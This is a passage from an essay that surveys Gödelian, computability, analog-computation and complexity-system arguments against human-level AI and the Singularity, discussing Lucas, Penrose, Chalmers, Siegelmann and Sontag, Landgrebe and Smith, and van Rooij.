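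Lucas answers that his opponent has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine would produce every statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody would take it for a mind. People do contradict themselves, but he compares that to a machine's occasional malfunction, since people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. This is a fair point against a machine that accepts every logical consequence of what it has already accepted. But a machine could also hold some contradictory beliefs without deriving everything from them, and drop one when it noticed the contradiction, as Lucas says people do.

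The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody concludes from this that other people's minds are more powerful than his, because being unable to assert one sentence about oneself is a very slight limitation.

I. J. Good, whose idea of an ultraintelligent machine began the modern discussion of the Singularity, disputed step 5 in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967). A machine can also follow Gödel's method. It can add G to its axioms, find the Gödel statement of the enlarged theory, add that, and continue. After infinitely many additions, it can treat the whole collection as one theory and start again. Continuing requires ever more ingenious names for the stages, and no program can name them all. Lucas would have to show that people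 can always name the next stage, and there is no evidence that they can.

A less formal version of Lucas's idea still has defenders. Klainerman writes that the human mind refuses to stay trapped in any finite space, and that whenever people become aware of a specific intellectual limit, they can take steps to overcome it. People often do this in mathematics, and he gives good examples, such as Galois's invention of a new theory to explain why equations of the fifth degree have no general solution by roots. But the argument from Gödel requires that people always succeed in overcoming such limits, and the history of mathematics can provide evidence only that they take steps to do so.

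### Penrose's two versions

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He applied it to mathematicians as a community, because they can convince one another by argument and so presumably share a method for recognising truth. If that method were an algorithm, they could construct its Gödel statement and see that it was true, which the algorithm could not do. The algorithm might be too obscure for anyone to recognise, but Penrose replied that mathematicians don't accept results just because rules they can't understand produce them. He said they break a proof into steps that each of them can see to be correct.

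Penrose restated the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) in terms of programs that never stop. He supposes that mathematicians have a procedure A for establishing that programs run forever, and that they know A is sound, meaning that it never gives a false result. Given a program and an input, A stops only if the program never stops on that input. A may sometimes run forever without giving an answer.

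We can now write a program K that takes the text of any program P and applies A to the question of whether P runs forever on its own text. If K stopped when run on its own text, that would be because A had stopped, and since A is sound, K would never stop. This is a contradiction, so K runs forever. A cannot establish this, because if it did, K would stop. But the mathematicians have just established it, using their knowledge that A is sound. Penrose concludes that human mathematicians do not use a *knowably sound* algorithm to find out what is true.

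The mathematics is correct, but the argument rules out only a knowably sound algorithm. Mathematicians might still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose thinks mathematicians' mistakes are correctable slips, which do not affect what they can establish on careful reflection. He argues that an algorithm nobody can recognise would have to come from evolution or learning, and that if these processes were computational, people could in principle write down their rules.

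But someone can know how a system came about without knowing that its output is sound. Engineers wrote the training procedure for every large language model and can run it again, yet they cannot certify that the resulting network makes only true statements. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how a brain evolved and what it had learned might still be unable to certify that its statements are all true.

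The 1994 book also contains a second argument, which tries to do without any independent evidence that the algorithm is sound. A mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F contains all the reasoning I can do that is beyond doubt. In short, "I am F".
2. My reasoning of this kind is sound, so if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the assumption "I am F". On that assumption, F′ is sound too.
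4. F′ is therefore consistent, and on the same assumption I can see that its Gödel statement is true.
5. Everything I can conclude from "I am F" is a theorem of F′, because F contains all my reasoning. So F′ proves its own Gödel statement.
6. By Gödel's theorem a consistent F′ cannot do that. So I am not F, whatever F may be.

Putnam's objection to Lucas does not work here, because the mathematician infers that F is sound from the supposition that F is his own reasoning, and never has to examine F.

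### Knowing that one is sound

Chalmers thought this second argument was the best in the book, but in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) he found the flaw in step 2. The mathematician assumes that he knows his own reasoning is sound, and Chalmers showed that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction.

A simplified version of the proof uses a statement S, which is true exactly when my reasoning does not establish S. If my reasoning did establish S, S would be false and my reasoning would be unsound. If I know that my reasoning is sound, I can therefore conclude that it does not establish S. But then S is true, and I have just established it by reasoning, which is a contradiction. The proof does not mention a machine or an algorithm, and the same contradiction would arise for a mind that no computer could imitate, so it cannot show that the mind is not a computer. The natural conclusion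 is that no reasoner of this kind, human or artificial, can be certain of its own soundness.

Penrose replied to his critics in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996) that his argument needed only statements that a particular computation never stops. He said that mathematicians' considered judgements about these statements are reliable in a way that their judgements about knowledge in general may not be. This restriction excludes S, which is about what someone's reasoning establishes. But step 2 is also a judgement about the mathematician's own reasoning, and nothing follows about F′ without it.

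There is some historical reason to doubt that mathematicians' reasoning is as reliable as Penrose claims. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be basic laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose can reply that mathematicians found and corrected the mistake, as he would expect. But Frege had reflected very carefully before he published and still missed the contradiction, so a mathematician's judgment that an axiom is "beyond doubt" does not guarantee that it is true.

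The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found several technical errors in the 1994 book, mainly about how sound or consistent F has to be. He thought Penrose could repair them, so they do not settle whether the argument works. His more interesting criticism was that a list of theorems is a poor description of what mathematicians do. They reach proofs by guesswork, analogy and trial and error, and a theory that captured everything they could prove would not explain how they found the proofs. Feferman thought a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

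LaForte, Hayes and Ford (1998), in *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism*, argue that Penrose switches between precise and vague meanings of his main terms. "Sound" has an exact meaning for a formal theory, which consists of definite statements. For a person it means something like "trustworthy on reflection", which is vague about which statements count and when. Gödel's theorem does not apply to the vague meaning, and if Penrose makes it exact, his claims about human knowledge lead to paradoxes like the one about S. LaForte, Hayes and Ford conclude that any similar argument will fail in the same way.

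### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both.

To see why, let *K* be all the arithmetical statements that people could ever come to know. Nobody can know a falsehood, so every statement in *K* is true, and *K* is consistent. If no program can list *K*, then no machine produces exactly what people can know, which is Gödel's first alternative. If some program can list *K*, then his theorem applies, and there is a true statement outside *K*. People can never know this statement or its negation, because the statement is outside *K* and the negation is false. The statement is therefore a problem beyond human powers, which is the second alternative.

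Gödel believed the first alternative because he shared Hilbert's confidence that human reason can answer every mathematical question it can pose. He did not claim to have proved it, but Lucas and Penrose, in effect, tried to prove it.

Peter Koellner (2018) examined these attempts in the two parts of *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized*. He wrote down exact rules for truth and for what an idealised mathematician can know. Gödel's disjunction follows from these rules, but the arguments of Lucas and Penrose for its first half fail. Penrose's second argument needs more elaborate rules, under which claims about truth can themselves be true or false. Koellner found that the argument fails under those rules too, and that neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted from the rules he used.

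Earlier results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson help to explain why. Under plausible rules for knowledge, an idealised mathematician can consistently know that he is some machine, but he cannot know which one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested this in 1967, arguing that Lucas had shown at most that a person who is a Turing machine cannot discover his own program.

### The premises about people

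Gödel's disjunction shows what follows if people's knowledge of arithmetic has certain properties, but mathematics cannot show that it has them. The argument against machines requires that people's judgements, after correction, be free of contradiction, and that people know this. It also requires that people be able to recognise the Gödel statement of any machine, including one whose description nobody could read in a lifetime.

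The argument also depends on idealised people who have unlimited time and memory. The statements that humans have proved, or will prove before they die out, form a finite list, and a trivial program could print any finite list. So a record of human achievement in mathematics, however long, could show at most that people exceed the machines that exist at the time, not that they exceed every Turing machine.

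*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" half of a planned book of debate, similarly concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. It argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. No such argument is generally accepted, as the halting proof is. The draft's conclusion is modest, because the absence of a proof of impossibility is weak evidence that anyone will succeed.

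Other critics claim an impossibility that is not strictly mathematical. Landgrebe and Smith argued in a book that nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system, because it is too complex. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that this is impossible in practice with present mathematical techniques. Unlike the halting result, a practical limit can be overcome with new techniques, but it still matters to a forecast with dates.

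If Penrose were right about mathematicians, some physical process in the brain would have to do what no Turing machine can, which would contradict the physical Church-Turing thesis. He accepts this implication, so he looked for new physics in the brain.

### Can machines build machines better than themselves?

The logician Selmer Bringsjord connects these limits to the Singularity. He co-wrote a refutation of Penrose's argument in 2000, but he thinks for other reasons that people are more powerful than Turing machines. He argues that if people process information in ways no Turing machine can, if AI runs on ordinary computers, and if an ordinary computer could carry out the process of creating new AI, then AI could never reach the human level, however many generations of machines it designed.

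The mathematical part of this is sound and easy to prove. Suppose one program writes a second, which writes a third, and so on. A single program can run the first, then run each new program as it is written. Self-improvement on ordinary computers therefore cannot compute anything that one Turing machine could not.

The third supposition is stronger than it seems. A blueprint is a finite text, so an ordinary computer could print the plans for any device that engineers could describe. If physics allowed devices that exceeded Turing machines, and human brains were such devices, a computer might work out how to build another. Bringsjord has to assume that this does not happen. Lucas and Penrose failed to prove the first supposition, and Bringsjord uses it only as a possibility, to show that human-level AI is not certain to arrive. He is right about that, but Chalmers never claimed certainty,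 and a possibility without evidence should not lower anyone's estimate of the chances very much.

Yampolskiy's reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh does not depend on what people can do. Walsh had pointed out that no growth in performance will make an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy agrees, but says that a system need not solve such problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Turing's limit applies to both a pocket calculator's program and the best AI system's, yet their abilities already differ enormously.

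An example from Šekrst and Skansi shows how hard a solvable problem can be. An organiser has to choose 100 of 400 philosophers for a conference without including any pair who do not get along. A program could solve this by checking every possible group. They put the number of groups at 3 × 10²⁷, but it is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion billion groups a second would need more than 10⁷⁰ years. Such limits affect people and machines long before undecidability does, and a more intelligent system can sometimes get around them by finding a method that skips most of the checking.

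Whether Yampolskiy's reply to Bringsjord succeeds depends on the definition of superintelligence. Good required his machine to surpass people in *all* intellectual activities, and if people could solve undecidable problems, no digital machine would qualify. But a digital machine could still design chips, write software and improve its successors. The Singularity requires those abilities, and nobody has shown that any of them involves solving an undecidable problem.

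In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord gives a more practical reason for doubt. He says the hard part is finding out what the processes are and describing them rigorously enough for a machine to run them, rather than making them run faster. This is close to the software objection, and machine learning weakens both in the same way.

Another argument is that a program can never produce anything better than itself. Mind Matters attributes a version to Winston Ewert, who contends that an algorithm can only construct a less sophisticated algorithm and that Kurzweil's Singularity is therefore impossible. This resembles a real theorem about algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. If one program prints the text of a second, the first is a description of the second, so the second cannot be much more complex than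 the first.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a related proof by Matt Mahoney. The first version of a program that rewrites itself and the number *n* are enough to describe its *n*th version, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits. A million rewrites therefore add only about twenty binary digits to the program's complexity.

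But complexity in this sense does not measure ability. A long string of random digits is extremely complex and does nothing. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, became far better than its designers at both games. The trained program need not be much more complex than the original code plus the random numbers used in training, because rerunning the training would reproduce it. Its skill came from an enormous amount of calculation, which algorithmic complexity does not count. The theorem also applies only to a closed system, and a machine can acquire complexity from outside by reading books, running experiments or taking measurements.

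In the same paper Yampolskiy sketches his own proof that recursive self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it changed its own code and then solved the problem, the change would count as part of its solution, so the program could solve the problem, which contradicts the supposition. The proof fails because "cannot" means "cannot yet" in the supposition, but the contradiction requires it to mean "never could". The same reasoning would show that no child could learn algebra. Yampolskiy did not treat the proof as final, since he still regarded the question as open.

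Self-knowledge raises a different difficulty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement depends on self-reference, since the same system makes and receives the improvements. Yampolskiy worries that a system would need all its memory to hold a model of itself and would have none left to record the result. This is not a serious problem for a program's text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can be rewritten to have access to its own complete description, and programmers regularly write short programs that print their own code. It is harder for a program to predict its own behaviour, because in general it has no faster way to find out what it will do than by running.

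Gödel's second theorem is a bigger obstacle. A cautious machine might refuse to replace itself unless it could prove that its successor was trustworthy. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the machine would have to prove that its own rules are sound. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, shows that no consistent theory strong enough for the theorem to apply can do this. The machine is then in the position Chalmers described for people. Another theorem, by Henry Rice, shows that no program can decide whether an *arbitrary* program has a given kind of behaviour, such as giving correct answers. Yampolskiy notes that this is less of an obstacle for programs designed for a purpose, since the designer can choose ones that are easier to check.

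These results limit what a machine can prove, but a machine can improve without proving that it will. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but searching for such proofs takes far too much computation in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025, uses tests instead of proofs. It changes the code of a programming agent, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps versions that do well. Some of the changes have made the agent better at making further changes. Klainerman points out that people chose the objectives and the tests, and he does not think such systems come close to the self-sustaining acceleration that the Singularity requires.

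## Stronger versions of the Church-Turing thesis and analog machines

Penrose's argument depends on a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the original thesis covers only instructions that a person can follow without insight, intuition or ingenuity. It therefore doesn't rule out such a process. Showing that a brain cannot compute more than a Turing machine requires a stronger thesis and an argument from physics.

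### From a clerk to any physical process

The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot. The efficient thesis, which computer scientists usually call the extended Church-Turing thesis, adds that a Turing machine able to toss coins can imitate any physical process without taking much longer. The number of steps may grow as a fixed power of the task's size *n*, such as *n*³, but not exponentially, like 2^*n*. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million and 2^*n* is about 10³⁰.

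People use the name "Church-Turing thesis" for all of these. The philosopher Jack Copeland warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia that some modern versions are "at best very distant relatives" of what Church and Turing proposed. He also named the "Church-Turing fallacy", the mistake of inferring from the original thesis that mental processes are computable. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher reports being astonished to find a perfect example in his own encyclopedia entry on AI, which stated that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

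Turing's student Robin Gandy made the best-known attempt to prove something about machines in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980). He considered machines that work in separate steps and whose present state determines the next one. He set four conditions:

- Each state has a finite description.
- There is a limit to how many levels of parts within parts the machine can have.
- The machine consists of small pieces of a limited number of kinds, which fit together in only one way.
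- What happens in each small region depends only on its neighbourhood.

The last condition reflects the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Gandy proved that a machine of this kind computes only what a Turing machine can, even if a huge number of its parts work at once. He also showed that weakening almost any of the conditions would allow imaginary machines that compute anything at all. But he deliberately left out analog machines, so his theorem does not apply to the brain if the brain is one.

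The physicist David Deutsch (1985) went further in *Quantum Theory, the Church-Turing Principle and the Universal Quantum Computer*. His principle is that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in finite form. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this because physical systems can vary continuously, and a machine that works with discrete symbols cannot match every possible state exactly. Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer, which he thought could. The Singularity doesn't require perfect simulation of every physical system.

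Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish three physical theses. The modest thesis covers only physical systems that compute. The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The super-bold thesis is that a Turing machine can also answer every question about how a physical system will behave, including whether it will ever reach a given state. This is a much stronger claim, because a Turing machine can simulate another machine step by step without being able to tell whether that machine will ever stop. According to Copeland and Shagrir, nobody yet knows whether any of the three is true.

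### What quantum computers threaten

A quantum computer works with qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Its state is a superposition of up to 2^*n* combinations of 0s and 1s, where *n* is the number of qubits. Each combination has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability of observing that combination. A Turing machine can write down all the amplitudes to any chosen precision and update them after each operation. For 300 qubits, the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. Turing machines can therefore compute anything that quantum computers can, so quantum computers don't contradict the physical thesis.

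They threaten the efficient thesis because the Turing machine may need much longer. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (Hangleiter, 2020) explains this with an experiment on light. Two identical photons meet at a half-silvered mirror, one from each side. They can leave by different exits if both pass through, with amplitude ½, or if both bounce off, with amplitude −½. These amplitudes cancel, so the photons always leave by the same exit. Hong, Ou and Mandel observed this in 1987.

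With more photons and a network of such mirrors, calculating the probability of a given result means adding up the amplitudes of every route to it. Two photons have 2 routes, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. There are shortcuts, but under every known method the work still grows exponentially as photons are added. Hangleiter notes that even producing results with the right statistics, without calculating any probability, is intractable for a classical computer, though photons produce them in the time they take to cross the table. The proof relies on unproven assumptions about computing that nearly all specialists accept, so it casts serious doubt on the efficient thesis but doesn't quite refute it.

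The randomness of quantum events doesn't help to answer a definite question, although no program can predict a truly random sequence. If a machine that tosses fair coins always stops and gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time, an ordinary program can work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer.

### A better case for analog machines

The mathematicians Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found a much more interesting challenge to the physical thesis. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994), they study networks with a fixed number of units, each of which updates its value by the rule

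*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = σ(Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*) + Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*u*ⱼ(*t*) + *c*ᵢ)

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is the value of unit *j* at step *t*, *u*ⱼ is an input that is either 0 or 1, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* are constant. In this section, the function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything below 0 into 0, and turns anything above 1 into 1.

What such a network can compute depends on its weights. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) gives the same ranking as Siegelmann and Sontag:

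| Weights | With unlimited time | With time that grows as a power of the input's length |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | What a finite automaton can compute | The same |
| Fractions | What a Turing machine can compute | What a Turing machine can compute in such a time |
| Exact real numbers | The answer to any yes-or-no problem about strings of 0s and 1s | What a Turing machine can compute in such a time with some free advice |

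A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. It can determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether it contains as many 1s as 0s, which would require counting without limit. "Advice" is a string that the machine receives without having to compute it. The advice can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, and its length can grow no faster than a power of the input's length.

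A fixed number of units can do the work of an unlimited tape by storing the tape in the digits of a unit's value. If the value is 0.1331 in base 4, dividing by 4 and adding 3/4 puts a new 3 at the front, giving 0.31331. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 removes it. So even a network with ordinary fractions for weights needs values with an unlimited number of digits. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), Siegelmann and Sontag had already reported that about a thousand units are enough for a network that can compute anything a Turing machine can.

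### A weight that contains the answers

An exact real weight can hold information that no program could generate. We can number every possible pair of a program and an input 1, 2, 3 and so on, then define a number *w* between 0 and 1 from these pairs. The *n*th digit of *w* in base 4 is 3 if the program in the *n*th pair stops on its input and 1 if it runs forever. If the programs in pairs 1, 3, 4 and 6 stop and those in pairs 2 and 5 do not, *w* begins 0.313313 in base 4, which is about 0.873 in decimal.

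A network can read off the answers one at a time. Starting with *x* = *w*, it repeats two calculations:

*d* = σ(3*x* − 1.5)

new *x* = σ(4*x* − 1 − 2*d*)

At first *x* is 0.873, so 3*x* − 1.5 is more than 1 and *d* is 1, which means the first program stops. The new *x* is about 0.492. Now 3*x* − 1.5 is below 0, so *d* is 0 and the second program runs forever. The next *x* is about 0.97, which gives *d* = 1 again. After *n* rounds, the network always has the correct answer for the *n*th pair. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap, since a number that starts with 1 is at most 0.5 and one that starts with 3 is at least 0.833. The network therefore never has to tell two very close numbers apart. Siegelmann and Sontag use the same idea in base 9.

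This network solves the halting problem by looking up answers already stored in *w*, so someone would have to know all the answers before building it. Trying weights at random wouldn't help. Almost every real number has digits that no program can print, but the probability that a random one contains the solution to the halting problem is zero.

An irrational weight doesn't by itself let a neural network compute more than a Turing machine can. The digits of π never end or repeat, but a short program can print them, so using π as a weight adds no power. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, made this precise by showing that a network's power depends on how much information its weights contain. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, find infinitely many levels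 between ordinary computation and the full power of real weights. They find a similar series of levels for networks whose weights change over time, as synapses do when a brain learns. Changing weights take a network beyond Turing machines only if the changes carry information that no program could generate.

They also consider networks with ordinary fractions for weights and a coin whose bias is an exact real number. The network can estimate the bias by tossing the coin many times, and use the digits of the bias as advice. Each additional binary digit takes about four times as many tosses, so the network gets far less advice in the same time than it would from a real weight.

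To explain what an exact real weight means, Siegelmann and Sontag compare it to the stiffness of a spring, which nobody can measure exactly but which still affects how the spring moves. They concede that over any limited time, a spring whose stiffness is a suitable fraction would behave in the same general way. They also prove that a digital machine can match the output of a network running for *T* steps if it keeps a number of binary digits proportional to *T*. The network's extra power therefore appears only when one unchanging number must work for runs of every length.

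The precision required soon becomes absurd. If *w* were stored as an electric charge, with one coulomb representing 1, it could hold no more than 31 digits in base 4, because charge comes in whole electrons and a coulomb is about 6 × 10¹⁸ of them. The network could then answer the halting problem for 31 programs, which a printed list could also do. Siegelmann and Sontag suggest that their networks might offer an answer to Penrose within ordinary computer science, but they admit that their work may be irrelevant to human thought, because researchers often consider neurons low-precision devices.

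### What noise does to these networks

Noise, the random variation that affects every physical quantity, also limits precision. In the network that reads *w*, each round multiplies any error by 4. If noise shifts *x* by one part in a thousand, the error after five rounds is about as large as *x*, and the remaining answers are useless.

*On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by Maass and Orponen, proves that noise can limit an analog machine to what a finite automaton can compute, however well the machine is designed. The proof covers any machine whose state is a point in a bounded region and whose noise shifts that state at random after every step. The noise must spread smoothly over nearby states, at least within each of a fixed number of zones, so that states very close together are about equally likely results. The machine must also give the right answer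 with a probability of at least ½ + ρ, where ρ is any fixed amount above zero. Under these conditions, the limit holds however small the noise is, even if the machine has exact real weights and unlimited time.

Roughly, this is because noise blurs the state. Two states that are much closer together than the width of the blur lead to almost the same probabilities for everything that happens afterwards, so the machine cannot use the difference between them to store information. A bounded region therefore has room for only a limited number of usefully different states. Maass and Orponen also show that if the noise can never exceed a small enough limit, a network can still simulate a given finite automaton without errors.

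Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no such limit, because very large shifts are rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that a network with this kind of noise cannot even reliably detect whether a long string began with a 0. At each step, the noise has at least a small probability *c* of erasing all the information stored in the network. The influence of the first symbol after *r* steps is therefore at most proportional to (1 − *c*)^*r*. If *c* is one in a thousand, that factor is less than one in ten thousand after 10,000 steps.

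The theorems describe what happens in the long run to a machine of fixed size, so they don't show that analog machines, or brains, are weaker than laptops. A laptop is also a finite automaton, strictly speaking, because its memory is finite, and its transistors are also subject to thermal noise. Maass and Orponen point out that their model includes noisy digital machines as a special case. But a good design can make *c* so small that the machine would run for longer than the age of the universe before forgetting anything important. The theorems count only against the claim that analog machines have powers beyond Turing's limit.

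### Can digital machines do whatever analog ones do?

Kurzweil claims that digital machines can match analog ones, because they can represent an analog quantity to any desired precision. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks are a mathematical counterexample, since no digital machine can match, on every input, a network that has *w* as a weight. But noise prevents anyone from building such a network, so Kurzweil is right about every noisy machine that the theorems cover. A critic could still argue that some quantity in the brain is free of noise or doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, but would need evidence from physics.

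The rounding errors that worry Thomas Ray can still grow quickly. If they double every millisecond, a digital model needs a thousand more binary digits for each additional second that it has to follow the brain exactly. But noise inside the brain grows in the same way, so if the same brain could start twice from the same state, its two histories would soon differ. A model can therefore differ from both histories and still be as good a copy as a second run of the brain would be. It has to reproduce the range of things the brain might do and how likely each one is.

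Digital machines also need less extra hardware to gain precision. To add one binary digit of precision, a digital designer adds a little circuitry, but an analog designer has to halve the noise. Averaging the outputs of *k* units with independent noise reduces the noise only by a factor of √*k*, so halving it takes four times as many units, and adding a base-4 digit takes sixteen times as many. At that rate, a brain that pooled all of its nearly hundred billion neurons to store a single quantity would gain only about nine base-4 digits. An analog device can still be faster or use less energy when a task needs little precision. That could make a digital copy of a brain expensive, but Kurzweil's claim is about whether a copy is possible, not what it would cost.

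### Who will supply the model?

Landgrebe and Smith accept much of this. They are materialists, and they don't say that the brain computes something uncomputable. They grant that a computer could simulate the brain if someone knew the equations that govern it and its exact starting state. In October 2026 they objected that nobody will ever have these, because the brain and its surroundings are *complex systems*, meaning that they evolve, exchange energy with their environment, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes, and that more computing power would make no difference because computers run mathematical models.

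The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories at one moment, so someone who watches one history for long enough learns about all of them. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6.

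The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins has about 52 cents, and only about 14 per cent of players make a profit. The average is high because a few players have very large winnings.

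Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training makes a network's average error small on a sample of examples, and that error is a good guide to its error on new examples if they come from the same probability distribution. Human life, in their view, is non-ergodic, so the situations a machine encounters later will always differ from those it trained on. They conclude that good performance in training and testing doesn't guarantee good performance later, and that nobody can ever take an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

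The gamble is a poor illustration of that conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two factors and the odds, and then correctly predict that the average will grow and the typical player will be ruined. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and that real complex systems lack its regularity. But then non-ergodicity isn't what prevents the modelling, and the argument depends on the further claim that human behaviour has no stable patterns for a machine to learn, which the gamble doesn't support.

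Landgrebe and Smith have better replies to two arguments for human-level AI. The first argument relies on the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function *f* on a closed, bounded region and any error ε above zero, there is a network *g* with a single hidden layer that satisfies |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε everywhere in that region. Some people infer that a large enough network could reproduce intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights, that it covers only a fixed region, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. All three points are correct, so the theorem provides little evidence about whether anyone will build an intelligent machine.

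The second argument relies on Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any physical system. The brain is a physical system, so nothing in principle prevents a simulation of it. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, as Copeland and Shagrir also judge, and that a simulation would need the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which no one could measure. This is a strong reason to give up hope of a perfect copy. But a programmer can reproduce everything a pocket calculator does without knowing the state of any of its astronomically many particles. Whether the brain can also be described more simply depends on measurements of neurons.

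Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history and couldn't predict an open environment. That is true, but people can't predict such an environment either. A simulation that responded to events as a person does would be as intelligent as that person.

### Learning without modelling a brain

Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to work, and that even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs it. This shows how much a brain depends on its own parts, but not that a different design would need the same ones. A language model learns from what people have written and doesn't need a description of neurons, so the difficulty of modelling 10²⁶ particles doesn't arise. Only the argument about changing distributions applies to it.

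That argument shows only that a trained system has no guarantee of success in new conditions, and people have no such guarantee either. The human brain evolved in past environments and each person learns from past experience, yet people can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, which is how Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe intelligence. If past experience was enough to produce that ability in people, they need to explain why it could not do so in a machine. They can reply that evolution worked on whole organisms for an immense time, while a program is trained only on records of behaviour. That difference suggests that the work will be long and difficult, but not that it is impossible. A machine can also keep learning after its release, as people do, though it would then be adapting to changes after they happen rather than anticipating them.

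Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show machines failing on sequences of text that were absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of even the sensible ones, so a model handles new sequences in almost every conversation. They must mean new kinds of situations. That is a fair test, but machines can pass it in part. OpenAI's agents, for example, already complete some of the company's own research tasks and fail at others. For machines *never* to reach human level, their progress would have to stop below it, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models are still making modest progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training text.

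They also say that nobody could ever supply training data for practical intelligence, the unconscious skill with which people handle objects and get through the day. Written text does contain little of it, but a robot can record what happens when it moves, much as a child does, so it is hard to justify ruling out such data forever.

### The claim that learning takes too long

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) make an objection of another kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They allow the engineer perfect data, as much of it as she wants, from an unchanging distribution of situations and human responses. They claim that learning to behave like a person is still intractable, so the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations. In simplified form, the task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given length,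 for which

P(*A*(*s*) is a human-like response to *s*) ≥ chance + ε

Here *s* is a situation drawn from the distribution, "chance" is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin that may shrink as situations get larger, though not too quickly. The program only has to do slightly better than random guessing.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. The task is to decide, given samples from a distribution, whether some short program predicts the responses perfectly or no short program does better than chance, when one of the two is true. An engineer with a fast method for learning human-like behaviour could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it did better than chance, she would know that a perfect program existed, and otherwise that none did. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly, and would also give a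 fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Almost no specialist believes that such a method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are at best "decoys", which look like human cognition without having it.

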